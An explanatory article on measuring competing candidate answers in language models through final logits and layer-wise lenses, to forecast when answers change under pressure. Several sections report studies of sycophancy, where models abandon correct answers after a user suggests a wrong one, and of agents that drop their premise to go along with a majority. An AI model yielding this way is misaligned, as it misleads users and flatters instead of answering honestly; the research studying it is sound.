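# Reading competing candidate answers inside language models to forecast behaviour under pressure

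## What competing candidate answers are and how their lead is measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a score for every piece of text that could come next, picks one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The user sees only the pieces the model picked, but anyone with access to the model's full outputs can also read the scores of the others. A model that answers A to a multiple-choice question has also scored B, C and D, and B's score may have been close to A's.

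A candidate answer is any answer the model could give, and the runner-up is the candidate with the second-highest score. Runners-up matter because a model is seldom asked a question under the same conditions every time. An operator may change the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A user may rephrase the question or object to the model's answer (pushback). An attacker may add text designed to bring out a different answer. Here, pressure means any such change that may alter the answer even though the question is the same.

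### From text to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe this computation as a running sum. Each token position carries a vector called the residual stream. In every layer an attention module gathers information from other positions and adds it to the stream, and then a second module, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms each position on its own and adds its result. After layer ℓ the residual stream is therefore

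h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything the modules of layers 1 to ℓ have added),

where h_0 is the vector of the input token. Since each layer only adds to what is there, the vector halfway up the stack is a partial sum of the final one, and it makes sense to look for half-formed answers in it.

At the last position of the prompt, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final residual stream vector into raw scores called logits. The matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit measures how well its vector lines up with the residual stream. Whether the model selects a token depends on both its own logit and those of competing tokens. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) makes this point in a study of models that answer wrongly even though researchers can decode the right answer from their internal vectors.

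A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(i) = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose a question has four options, and the prompt ends at the answer slot, the position where the next token would be the answer. The model gives the letters A, B, C and D logits of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The calculation below ignores the rest of the vocabulary.

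| Candidate | Logit | e^logit | Probability | A's lead in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 54.6 | 0.70 | – |
| B | 3 | 20.1 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| C | 1 | 2.7 | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| D | 0 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 4.0 |

Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the token with the highest probability, so it answers A every time. Under sampling, it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it answers A about 70% of the time and B about 25% of the time, even though the question and the model are the same.

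### Gap, push and flip

The gap is the lead of the chosen answer over a named rival, as a difference of log-probabilities. Softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, so the total cancels:

gap = log p(A) − log p(B) = z_A − z_B = 4 − 3 = 1.0

A gap of 1.0 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. Its value does not depend on C, on D or on how many other tokens the vocabulary contains, which makes it convenient for comparing prompts. (The same property causes trouble later on.)

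Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used this gap in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* to study models that give in to wrong suggestions. They presented each multiple-choice question twice, once alone and once with a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" in front of it, and read the logits of the answer letters at the same position both times. The push is the gap before the prompt changes minus the gap after. For the model's answer to change from A to B, which is called a flip, the push towards B must be at least as large as the original gap.

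In the example, a push of 0.6 towards B cuts A's lead from 1.0 to 0.4, and the model still answers A. A push of 1.4 turns the lead into −0.4, and the answer flips to B. If each push only raises B's logit, the probabilities of A and B become 0.58 and 0.39 after the mild push, and 0.39 and 0.58 after the strong one. Counting only changed answers misses the effect of the mild push. Yao and colleagues object to flip counts because a model that flips rarely may be hard to move, or it may simply have started with large leads, since a push of 1.4 would not flip an answer with a lead of 4.

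A push larger than the gap means that B has overtaken A, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will answer B, because a third option may have risen above both. Yao and colleagues say such cases are rare and attribute them to drift on questions where the model only weakly favoured its answer.

Real pushes can be far larger than these. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) tested OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. On one question the model gave B a probability of 63.7%, C 20.7% and D 14.2%, so B led C by about 1.1. When the prompt opened by asking whether the answer was C, the probability of C rose to 98.9% and that of B fell to about 1%, a push of roughly 5.7. When the prompt named A and D together, D rose to 99.9%, while A stayed near zero, where it had started. Across the benchmark, Arvin found that suggestions hardly moved options that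 were initially very likely or very implausible.

### Three places to find the rivals

Reading candidate answers from the final logits takes the least compute, because one pass of the model over the prompt produces all of them. Researchers can also read candidates from the intermediate layers with a lens, which is a method for turning an intermediate layer's vector into scores over the vocabulary. A lens gives every candidate a score at every layer, so a researcher can see whether B was ahead halfway through the layers before A overtook it. When a model writes a paragraph before answering, some competing answers lie in other paragraphs it might have written. Restarting the model many times from one point in the text and counting the final answers gives the outcome distribution, which is the share of continuations that end in each answer.

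Research on all three addresses two questions. The first is whether the rival answers behave like accumulating evidence. In a standard account of quick perceptual judgements in people and animals, noisy evidence adds up over time until there is enough for a decision, and candidates that gain and lose ground from layer to layer suggest a similar process. The second is whether the rivals forecast behaviour under pressure, so that an answer which won narrowly is the one that changes at a higher temperature, in a paraphrase, after a user's objection or under an adversarial prompt. The runners-up could be useful for forecasting even if they don't behave like accumulating evidence.

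A researcher must first decide which candidates to compare. A fixed set of option letters is the simplest choice, because the candidates are few and each is a single token. Yao and colleagues used only option letters because free answers need a second model to grade them, and the grader's behaviour then affects the measurement. If the question has no listed options, a researcher can compare the first tokens of the likely answers, or add up the probabilities of whole answers that mean the same thing. With any of these choices, the measured gap can misrepresent how close the candidates were.

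### Synonyms that split probability

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the best-known of these faults in *Surface Form Competition*. A language model spreads its probability over strings of text, so different strings that express the same answer compete for it. In one example, the question is what a person should use to get under water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". Much of the model's probability may go to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list, and "whirlpool bath" can then lose to "puddle" even though the model heavily favours baths of some kind. In another, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but reverses the order when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A.".

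When incorrect answers split probability between them, a model can appear to prefer the correct answer even if it doesn't. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that came with both correct and incorrect solutions, then checked how often a model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one. The figure rose from 47% when the errors followed one false rule to 79% when they followed two. The increase came from the incorrect answers dividing their probability. When Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the incorrect forms, the correct solution's share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two. An earlier version of the work based its main argument on the increase, and Krestnikov withdrew that argument.

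Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, derived a bound on the effect of synonyms. If the probability left outside the listed options is smaller than the difference in probability between the top two, counting synonyms cannot change the winner. With 0.55 on "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 on "puddle", the remainder is 0.10, and even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer's total would reach only 0.45. Synonyms can still shrink the lead, however. In this worst case, the log-probability lead of "whirlpool bath" falls from 0.45 to 0.20, so a forecaster who relied on the uncorrected figure would overstate the lead by more than a factor of two.

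Listing the options with letters in the prompt nearly removes the problem. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that with one worked example in this format, the letters received close to 100% of the probability in all six models they tested. But two of the models, neither trained to follow instructions, became less accurate when the prompt showed the options.

For words, the usual remedy is to add up the probabilities of each word's different spellings. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) uses each candidate word in lower case and with an initial capital, each with and without a leading space, because models treat these as different tokens. It then sums the probabilities of the distinct first tokens. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) does the same for the variants of "True" and "False", then takes the difference between the logarithms of the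 two sums to measure the gap between the two meanings.

To compare whole answers, a researcher must decide in advance which phrasings count as the same answer. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a clinical example in which "urgent review" has probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation", which means the same, has 0.15. An equivalent prompt changes the figures to 0.20 and 0.40. Comparing only the most probable phrases would register a change of answer, but the two phrases together have probability 0.60 under both prompts. Dixon also keeps a separate entry for text that fits none of the groups. Without it, a researcher who rescales the group probabilities to sum to 1 cannot tell how much of the model's probability the groups originally covered.

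### Letters that win because of where they stand

One weakness of answer letters is that a model may favour one of them regardless of which option it labels. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two possible reasons. The model may favour a token, because "A" is more common in English text than "D", or a position, such as the last option it read. Moving the correct answer from letter to letter reveals the bias but not which of the two causes it. In that study, some models avoided D.

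Position bias is smaller in large models but has not disappeared. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst letters. When models answered directly, without worked examples, the gap was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but did not change it for GPT-5.2. On Chinese versions of the questions, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning. Li and colleagues found almost no position bias in models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

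Researchers have two main corrections for the effect of option order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, asking each question once for every rotation of the options. The paper proved that a common bias score equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew. The flip rate is the share of questions whose chosen option changes with the order, and the positional skew measures how unevenly the changing answers are spread across the letters. One correction estimates the model's general preference for A, B, C and D and divides this preference out of the probabilities. It reduced the skew but left almost all the flips. The other multiplies each option's probability in the given order by its probability in the reversed order and picks the option with the largest product. It stopped about a third of the flipping questions from flipping,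 in part because the answers to some of them settled on the same wrong option in every order.

Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding log-probabilities. If the text of option A leads the text of option B by 1.0 in log-probability in the given order and trails it by 0.4 in the reverse order, its average lead is 0.3. If we assume for simplicity that position adds a fixed amount to the score, the other 0.7 of the original lead came from position. A forecaster who reads only the given order would mistake a near tie for a moderate lead.

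Ok and colleagues also provide early evidence that the lead can forecast changes in a model's answer. When the two leading options were close in probability in the original order, the answer was much more likely to change after the options were reordered. The usual measure of such forecasts is AUROC, the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen item whose answer changes above one whose answer does not. The median was 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Reordering is among the mildest forms of pressure, however, and the study does not establish whether the model's uncertainty causes the changes.

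### Scores that disagree with the written answer

A reading at the answer slot assumes that the model is about to answer there. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the top-scoring letter with the answer in the text that six chat models then wrote. On survey questions, the two differed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 13.3% for the 70-billion version. Many replies opened with a preamble such as "Sure", and others were refusals. On MMLU, the 7-billion version scored 41.0% when its answers were taken from the text and 34.9% when they were taken from the first token.

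Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, describe a subtler failure, in which the first token is a valid option letter but isn't meant as an answer. For example, a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C" is counted as choosing A. To avoid this, they write the opening of the reply for the model, such as "The correct option is:", and read the scores after it. On MMLU, this raised the share of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B's top token was an option letter from 9.5% to 99.3%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%, so the opening needs testing on each model.

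Comparing only the permitted answers may hide the fact that the model is about to give a different one. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, gave models a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to reply with a letter, and then asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right: 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. On one such item, Qwen3-4B put nearly all its probability on the letter A, because it was about to answer the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers together held about five parts in a trillion. Rescaled to sum to 1, they still looked like a forecast, but across three Qwen3 models that forecast ranked the readers' success no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.49). Adding an answer stem raised the AUROC to 0.62. The gap between two permitted answers does not reveal this problem, because it measures only how probable they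 are relative to each other.

Guo and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the whole vocabulary before trusting the options. A researcher should check that the probabilities of the options' first tokens add up to roughly one half or more, and see which token ranks first overall. A low total doesn't prove that the reading fails. In another test, "True" and "False" had almost no probability, but comparing their scores still separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.86 on a set of trivia questions. Researchers can only establish whether a particular reading works by comparing it with known outcomes.

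Letter scores and written answers agree well when the prompt strictly limits the answer format. Yao and colleagues asked for a single letter and ended the prompt with "Answer:". The top-scoring letter matched the letter the model wrote on at least 98.5% of rows for every model and dataset, except for two models without chat training that sometimes wrote no letter.

### Answers several tokens long

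Free answers often run to more than one token, and their first tokens may coincide: "New York" and "New Delhi" can both begin with "New", in which case the first logit cannot tell them apart. The full probability of an answer is a product,

P(answer) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

where each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it. As no factor exceeds 1, longer answers tend to score lower. Krestnikov traced an apparent preference for false solutions to this effect: the false ones were shorter by 0.58 tokens on average, and roughly half of the preference disappeared in a comparison of solutions of equal length.

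One common correction averages the log-probability over the answer's tokens. A three-token answer with a probability of 0.8 at each token has a total probability of 0.51, so it ranks below a one-token answer with 0.60, but averaging ranks it above. Holtzman and colleagues proposed another correction, which divides the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic lead-in, so that phrases that are rare in any context are not penalised for it. Neither correction is best on every test. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the largest GPT-3 model scored 33.2% with raw probabilities, 43.8% with averaging and 58.0% with division. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the likeliest continuation of a passage, the scores were 57.6%, 77.2% and 53.5%. Wiegreffe and colleagues later found that division generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models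 they tested when the prompt listed the options.

These corrections are meant to help choose the right answer, and the corrected scores no longer measure how likely the model is to write each one. To forecast behaviour, it is better to use the uncorrected probability of each whole answer, summed over the phrasings that share its meaning. Nobody can list every phrasing of a free-form answer, so in practice researchers draw many samples and group them by meaning. Wiegreffe and colleagues call this estimate inherently noisy.

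## Reading candidates layer by layer with lenses

A researcher can see how the candidates compared before the last layer by applying a lens to the residual stream vector at the answer slot after an intermediate layer. The three main lenses can give very different readings of the same vector, because each assumes a different relationship between intermediate vectors and words. All three require the model's weights, so outside researchers can apply them only to open-weight models.

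### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, the oldest of the three, in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The lens needs no training. It takes the vector h_ℓ after layer ℓ and applies the two operations that a model normally applies only after its last layer: a normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size, and the unembedding matrix W_U.

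logit lens(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

This amounts to setting everything the later layers add to zero. It asks what the model would say if it stopped at layer ℓ.

The lens might not work, because a model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer and still compute the same output, and the unembedding would then turn the intermediate vectors into nonsense. According to nostalgebraist, transformers tend not to do this because their additive design makes it easy to keep the same coordinates, and because training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. When nostalgebraist tried the lens on OpenAI's GPT-2, the early guesses were often wrong but sensible. For the word after "GPT-3, an", they included "enormous" and "massive".

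Suppose a five-layer model receives the four-option question on which its final logits are 4 for A and 3 for B. The scores at the earlier layers are invented.

| Layer | Score of A | Score of B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

B leads through the first three layers, and A overtakes it at layer 4. B's lead at layer 3 is 0.8, so if the model stopped there, B would be about 2.2 times as probable as A. The layer trajectory, the sequence of a candidate's scores from the first layer to the last, shows this early lead, while the final logits show only that B finished 1.0 behind.

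The sign of the gap in such a table is easier to trust than its size. In many current models the normalisation divides the vector by its overall size r, so that, apart from a fixed rescaling of each coordinate,

gap at layer ℓ = (u_A − u_B) · h_ℓ / r

where u_A and u_B are the unembedding vectors of the two letters. Dividing by r cannot change which letter leads, but it can change the lead. If a layer added only material unrelated to either letter and this doubled r, B's lead would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 although nothing had counted against B. It also helps to look at the whole vocabulary, as Guo and colleagues recommend for the final layer. If both letters rank thousands of places down at layer 1, a gap of −0.1 between them means very little.

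The lens also fails on some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that on the open models BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. Averaged over many positions, its distribution differed from the model's final one by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

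This kind of bias could produce the whole pattern in the table. If the lens gave B an extra 0.8 over A at layer 3 on every question, B's lead there would be an artefact. Averaging the layer-3 gap over many questions with shuffled options would reveal the bias. Belrose and colleagues conclude that a logit-lens trajectory cannot be treated as a belief responding to new evidence, because an observer should not be able to predict which way a rational reasoner's beliefs will drift.

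### The tuned lens

To correct these faults, Belrose and colleagues put a learned translation in front of the logit lens:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = logit lens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Each layer has its own matrix A_ℓ and constant vector b_ℓ. The vector approximates the average of what the later layers add, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix corrects for the way coordinates drift from layer to layer. Training changes only A_ℓ and b_ℓ, bringing the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution, as measured by KL divergence. It uses ordinary text without labelled answers, and a full set of lenses took under an hour to train on eight graphics processors.

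The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better at every depth. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Researchers can often reuse a lens trained on a base model to study a chat model derived from it. In one test on Vicuna 13B, a chat version of LLaMA 13B, a lens trained on LLaMA did nearly as well as one trained on Vicuna.

Like the logit lens, the tuned lens estimates what the model would output if it stopped at a given layer. But the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so its reading is a forecast of that output and may include an answer that the layer's vector does not yet contain. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic observed this in their model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they compared lenses on a question that the model answers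 with "red" after working out the unspoken step "Mars". On a layer scale from 0 to 100, the tuned lens read "red" from layer 38 onward, and "Mars" appeared only at some layers, lower in its rankings.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the matrix A_ℓ did almost nothing in the first third of the layers. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from the constant b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. A gap between answers A and B in those layers would therefore mostly reflect how often the model produces each letter in general. In the invented example, a tuned lens might show A ahead from layer 1, which would better predict the model's answer but hide B's early lead.

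### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, is meant to show what an intermediate vector disposes the model to output, now or later. It uses a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final vector changes when one number in the intermediate vector changes slightly.

To fit the lens, a researcher runs the model on a passage of ordinary text and computes the derivatives of the final vectors at position t and at every later position t′ with respect to the intermediate vector at t. Averaging over positions and passages gives one matrix per layer, which then takes the place of all the layers that follow:

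J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand passages of 128 tokens, though in their tests a lens averaged over ten passages already outperformed the other two lenses. Fitting takes one backward pass through the network for each dimension of the vector. After that, a reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

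The averaging separates a general disposition to say a word from how one particular context uses it. Including later positions allows the lens to detect a word that the model is holding for use several tokens later. Using derivatives instead of a trained fit is meant to keep the lens from reporting conclusions before the model reaches them. A trained fit captures everything that tends to accompany a vector, including the conclusions that later layers usually draw from it, while a derivative measures only what would change if the vector were slightly different.

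The contrast between derivative and fit is less sharp in theory than it sounds. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if intermediate vectors followed a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional version of the bell curve, the average derivative would exactly equal the slope of the best linear fit by least squares:

average of J = Cov(f(h_ℓ), h_ℓ) · Cov(h_ℓ)⁻¹

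Here f(h_ℓ) is the average final vector at the current and later positions, and Cov denotes covariance. If the vectors were Gaussian, the Jacobian lens would be a kind of regression. It would still differ from the tuned lens because it targets later positions as well as the current one and has no constant term. Real vectors are not Gaussian, so the two approaches also differ in their slopes.

### Finding answers the model never gives

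A lens that estimates the next token shows a candidate only while it is a plausible next token. This is enough to compare option letters at the answer position, but it can miss an answer that the model computed and then discarded, or one that it keeps available while writing something else.

The explainer *J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the lower layers give possible continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24. "Spiders" would be a poor continuation of the sentence, so a lens that predicts the next token is unlikely to rank it highly.

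Gurnee and colleagues tested this more broadly with six sets of prompts, each of which required the model to work out a known concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. They checked how often each lens placed the concept among its top tokens at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its advantage over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and larger for poetry, arithmetic and multilingual prompts. The tuned lens came last, and it found almost nothing when the next token was a full stop or a line break. When the task was to predict the model's next token, however, the tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network. The tuned lens is therefore better for predicting the model's answer, while the Jacobian and logit lenses are better for finding candidates that the model won't output.

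The Jacobian lens can also rank competing answers. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They compared how the lens scores and the model's output logits ranked ten candidate answers just before the model gave the name. Across fourteen categories, the two rankings usually agreed closely, and the agreement grew towards the later layers.

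However, a word in a Jacobian-lens reading may not be a rival answer. For example, "spider" was an intermediate step toward "eight" and never competed with it. A word may also appear because the model is about to mention it in order to reject it. The lens score for B is not the probability that the model will answer B, and a gap of 1.0 between two scores does not mean odds of 2.7 to 1.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) applies both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to AI agents that yield to a majority and stop voicing the premise they began with. The study looks for the abandoned premise at the position where the agent's answer begins. Many names span several tokens, so it scores each name by the best rank among the first tokens of its important words, excluding any token that two rival names share. It leaves out the last layer, where the two lenses give identical readings. A candidate that appears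 only in that layer adds no information beyond the output logits.

### Where the readings fail

In roughly the first third of the network, Jacobian-lens readings are noisy and mostly impossible to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words or the lens fails to read that content. Yan and colleagues identify two errors that would cause the lens to fail in this way. No single matrix can reproduce the nonlinear computation of the later layers, and the average derivative differs from the best linear fit when the vectors are not Gaussian. In the open model Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller at layers closer to the output.

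A single average is crude, and two modifications address this. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total strength of the derivatives. Fitting the lens on only the strongest 10% to 20% of positions made it considerably better at finding intermediate concepts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) divides each layer's vectors into eight clusters, computes a separate average for each cluster, and combines the results.

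All three lenses score single tokens, which seriously limits their use on free-form answers. A lens can score "whirl" or "bath" but has no entry for "whirlpool bath". Gurnee and colleagues describe a partial remedy for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the model's internal vectors over passages that end just before the word would appear, and used the average to build a direction for it. The method shares some of the tuned lens's faults, because it also learns from what usually precedes a word. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the same problem. Even with a larger vocabulary, a reading would still be a list of words that doesn't show how they fit together. If the list contains "B" and "wrong", a reader can't tell whether B is wrong or some other option is.

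The lens may also need adapting to the model's design. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that pass their vectors through the same layers repeatedly. A lens aimed at the final state, as in the original method, gave no usable readings on either of the two looped models tested. Aiming it at a different target that the vector could reach made the readings usable.

Replications have had mixed results. One team reproduced several of the original experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and needed only 25 passages to fit its lens. An attempt on GPT-2 failed: the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the lens for the small model on 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference. These next-token results are consistent with the original paper,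 in which the Jacobian lens was also the worst at predicting the next token. The lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, which is more damaging because its use of later positions should have helped there.

The failure has a limited scope because GPT-2 medium has only 355 million parameters, the logit lens works unusually well on the GPT-2 family, and the attempt did not test whether the lens could find unspoken intermediate concepts. Still, it shows that the lens may not work on a new model, so a sensible first step is to try it on questions whose intermediate steps are known.

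### Whether the model uses what a lens can read

A lens may place B near the top of its list at layer 3 even though B has no effect on the answer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict something from a model's internal vectors, have the same problem. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a 2021 method by Elazar and colleagues that removes the information a probe has found and then measures the model's behaviour. A probe's accuracy in reading a property did not necessarily match how much the task depended on that property.

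Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. "Spanish" was equally readable in the Jacobian lens whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or detect a sentence in another language. They then replaced the internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", which affected only the first two tasks. The model now named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and spotted an inserted French sentence.

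A lens can also miss information that the model has represented. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke them at about the right place, which requires some record of their length, but no number appeared in the lens. A candidate's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model has not represented it.

The standard test of whether a model uses an internal vector is activation patching, which copies the vector from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its internal vectors, then runs the second and replaces one of its vectors with the corresponding saved vector. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the saved vector carried information about the landmark that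 the later layers used.

The same procedure can trace a user's suggestion through the five-layer example. Suppose that "I think the answer is B" again exerts the push of 1.4 that turns A's lead of 1.0 into −0.4. The researcher copies the layer-3 vector at the answer slot from the plain run into the run with the suggestion, and lets layers 4 and 5 finish the computation. If the gap then rises to 0.8, the share of the push that the patch has undone is

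(0.8 − (−0.4)) / (1.0 − (−0.4)) = 1.2 / 1.4 ≈ 0.86

so most of the suggestion's effect had reached the answer slot by layer 3. The same patch at layer 5 would restore the whole gap, since the last vector alone determines the logits, and would reveal nothing about how the model got there.

Copying from the plain run into the altered one tests whether a vector is sufficient to restore the original answer, while copying the other way tests whether the original vector was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, disrupting one changes nothing, although restoring either would be enough to recover the answer. Some models also have backup components that become active when the usual ones fail. In one study, these made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component looked far less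 important than it was.

Copying a whole vector transfers everything in it, including information unrelated to B. To test a single concept, Gurnee and colleagues measure how strongly the vector points in the lens directions of two words, then swap the two strengths and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. When the question was how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a related set of swaps, the failures were concentrated in cases where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly.

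One of their experiments comes close to a contest between candidate answers. The prompt listed a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, then described the latest outcome as having made the model happy or sad. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these contents between the two prompts reversed the model's choice in both cases.

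Barez and colleagues consider this usefulness for interventions an advantage of the Jacobian lens over the other two, which serve mainly for reading. The tuned lens does have some causal support. Belrose and colleagues erased the directions that most affected the lens's output at one layer of a Pythia model, and found that the same directions tended to have the largest effects on the model's own output (a rank correlation of 0.89). This shows that the lens and the model depend on similar features in general, but not that the model used a particular candidate on a particular question.

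Rival answers are harder to test than intermediate steps. Strengthening the direction for B in the last layers raises B's logit almost by definition, so a flip from A to B would not show that the model had been considering B. For intermediate steps, Gurnee and colleagues could rule out such a direct effect on the output because swapping a step took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer. The same check doesn't work for a rival answer, because the concept being tested is itself a possible output. A more informative test would weaken B in the middle layers and see whether anything other than B's own score changes, such as A's lead over C.

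A candidate can help with forecasting even if the model does not use it. For example, B's score at layer 3 might predict flips because it correlates with something else that causes them. Such a forecast is more likely to fail when conditions change. A patching experiment only partly guards against this because, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, its results apply only to the kinds of prompts compared. Patching between a plain question and one with a user's suggestion does not show what would happen if the prompt were paraphrased.

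## How candidates rise and fall across a model's layers

In the five-layer example, B led until A overtook it at layer 4. Lens readings of real models show similar contests, but they also show many apparent contests that have little to do with the answer, especially in the early layers.

### From common words to answer options

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four open models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B). They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top-ranked next token at every layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of these tokens were among the ten most frequent in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60% to 80% of the early top-ranked tokens. When the first layer's top token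 was rare, the final layer's top token was almost always different.

Gupta and colleagues call the top candidates in early layers statistical guesses. These layers have incorporated little context, and without it a common word is the most likely to be right. But the lens could produce the same pattern, because the constant it adds to every vector could favour common words whatever the input.

Gupta and colleagues ran two checks on the lens. The average probability it gave each token in the early layers matched the average in the final layer, so it was not overstating the frequency of common words. They also retrained the lens after cutting the weight of "the" in training by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent early leader. The retraining is evidence against a fault in how the lens learns. The matching averages are weaker evidence, because the lens would produce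 them even if the vectors held no information about the next word. Either way, there is little reason to treat a first-layer leader as a rival answer.

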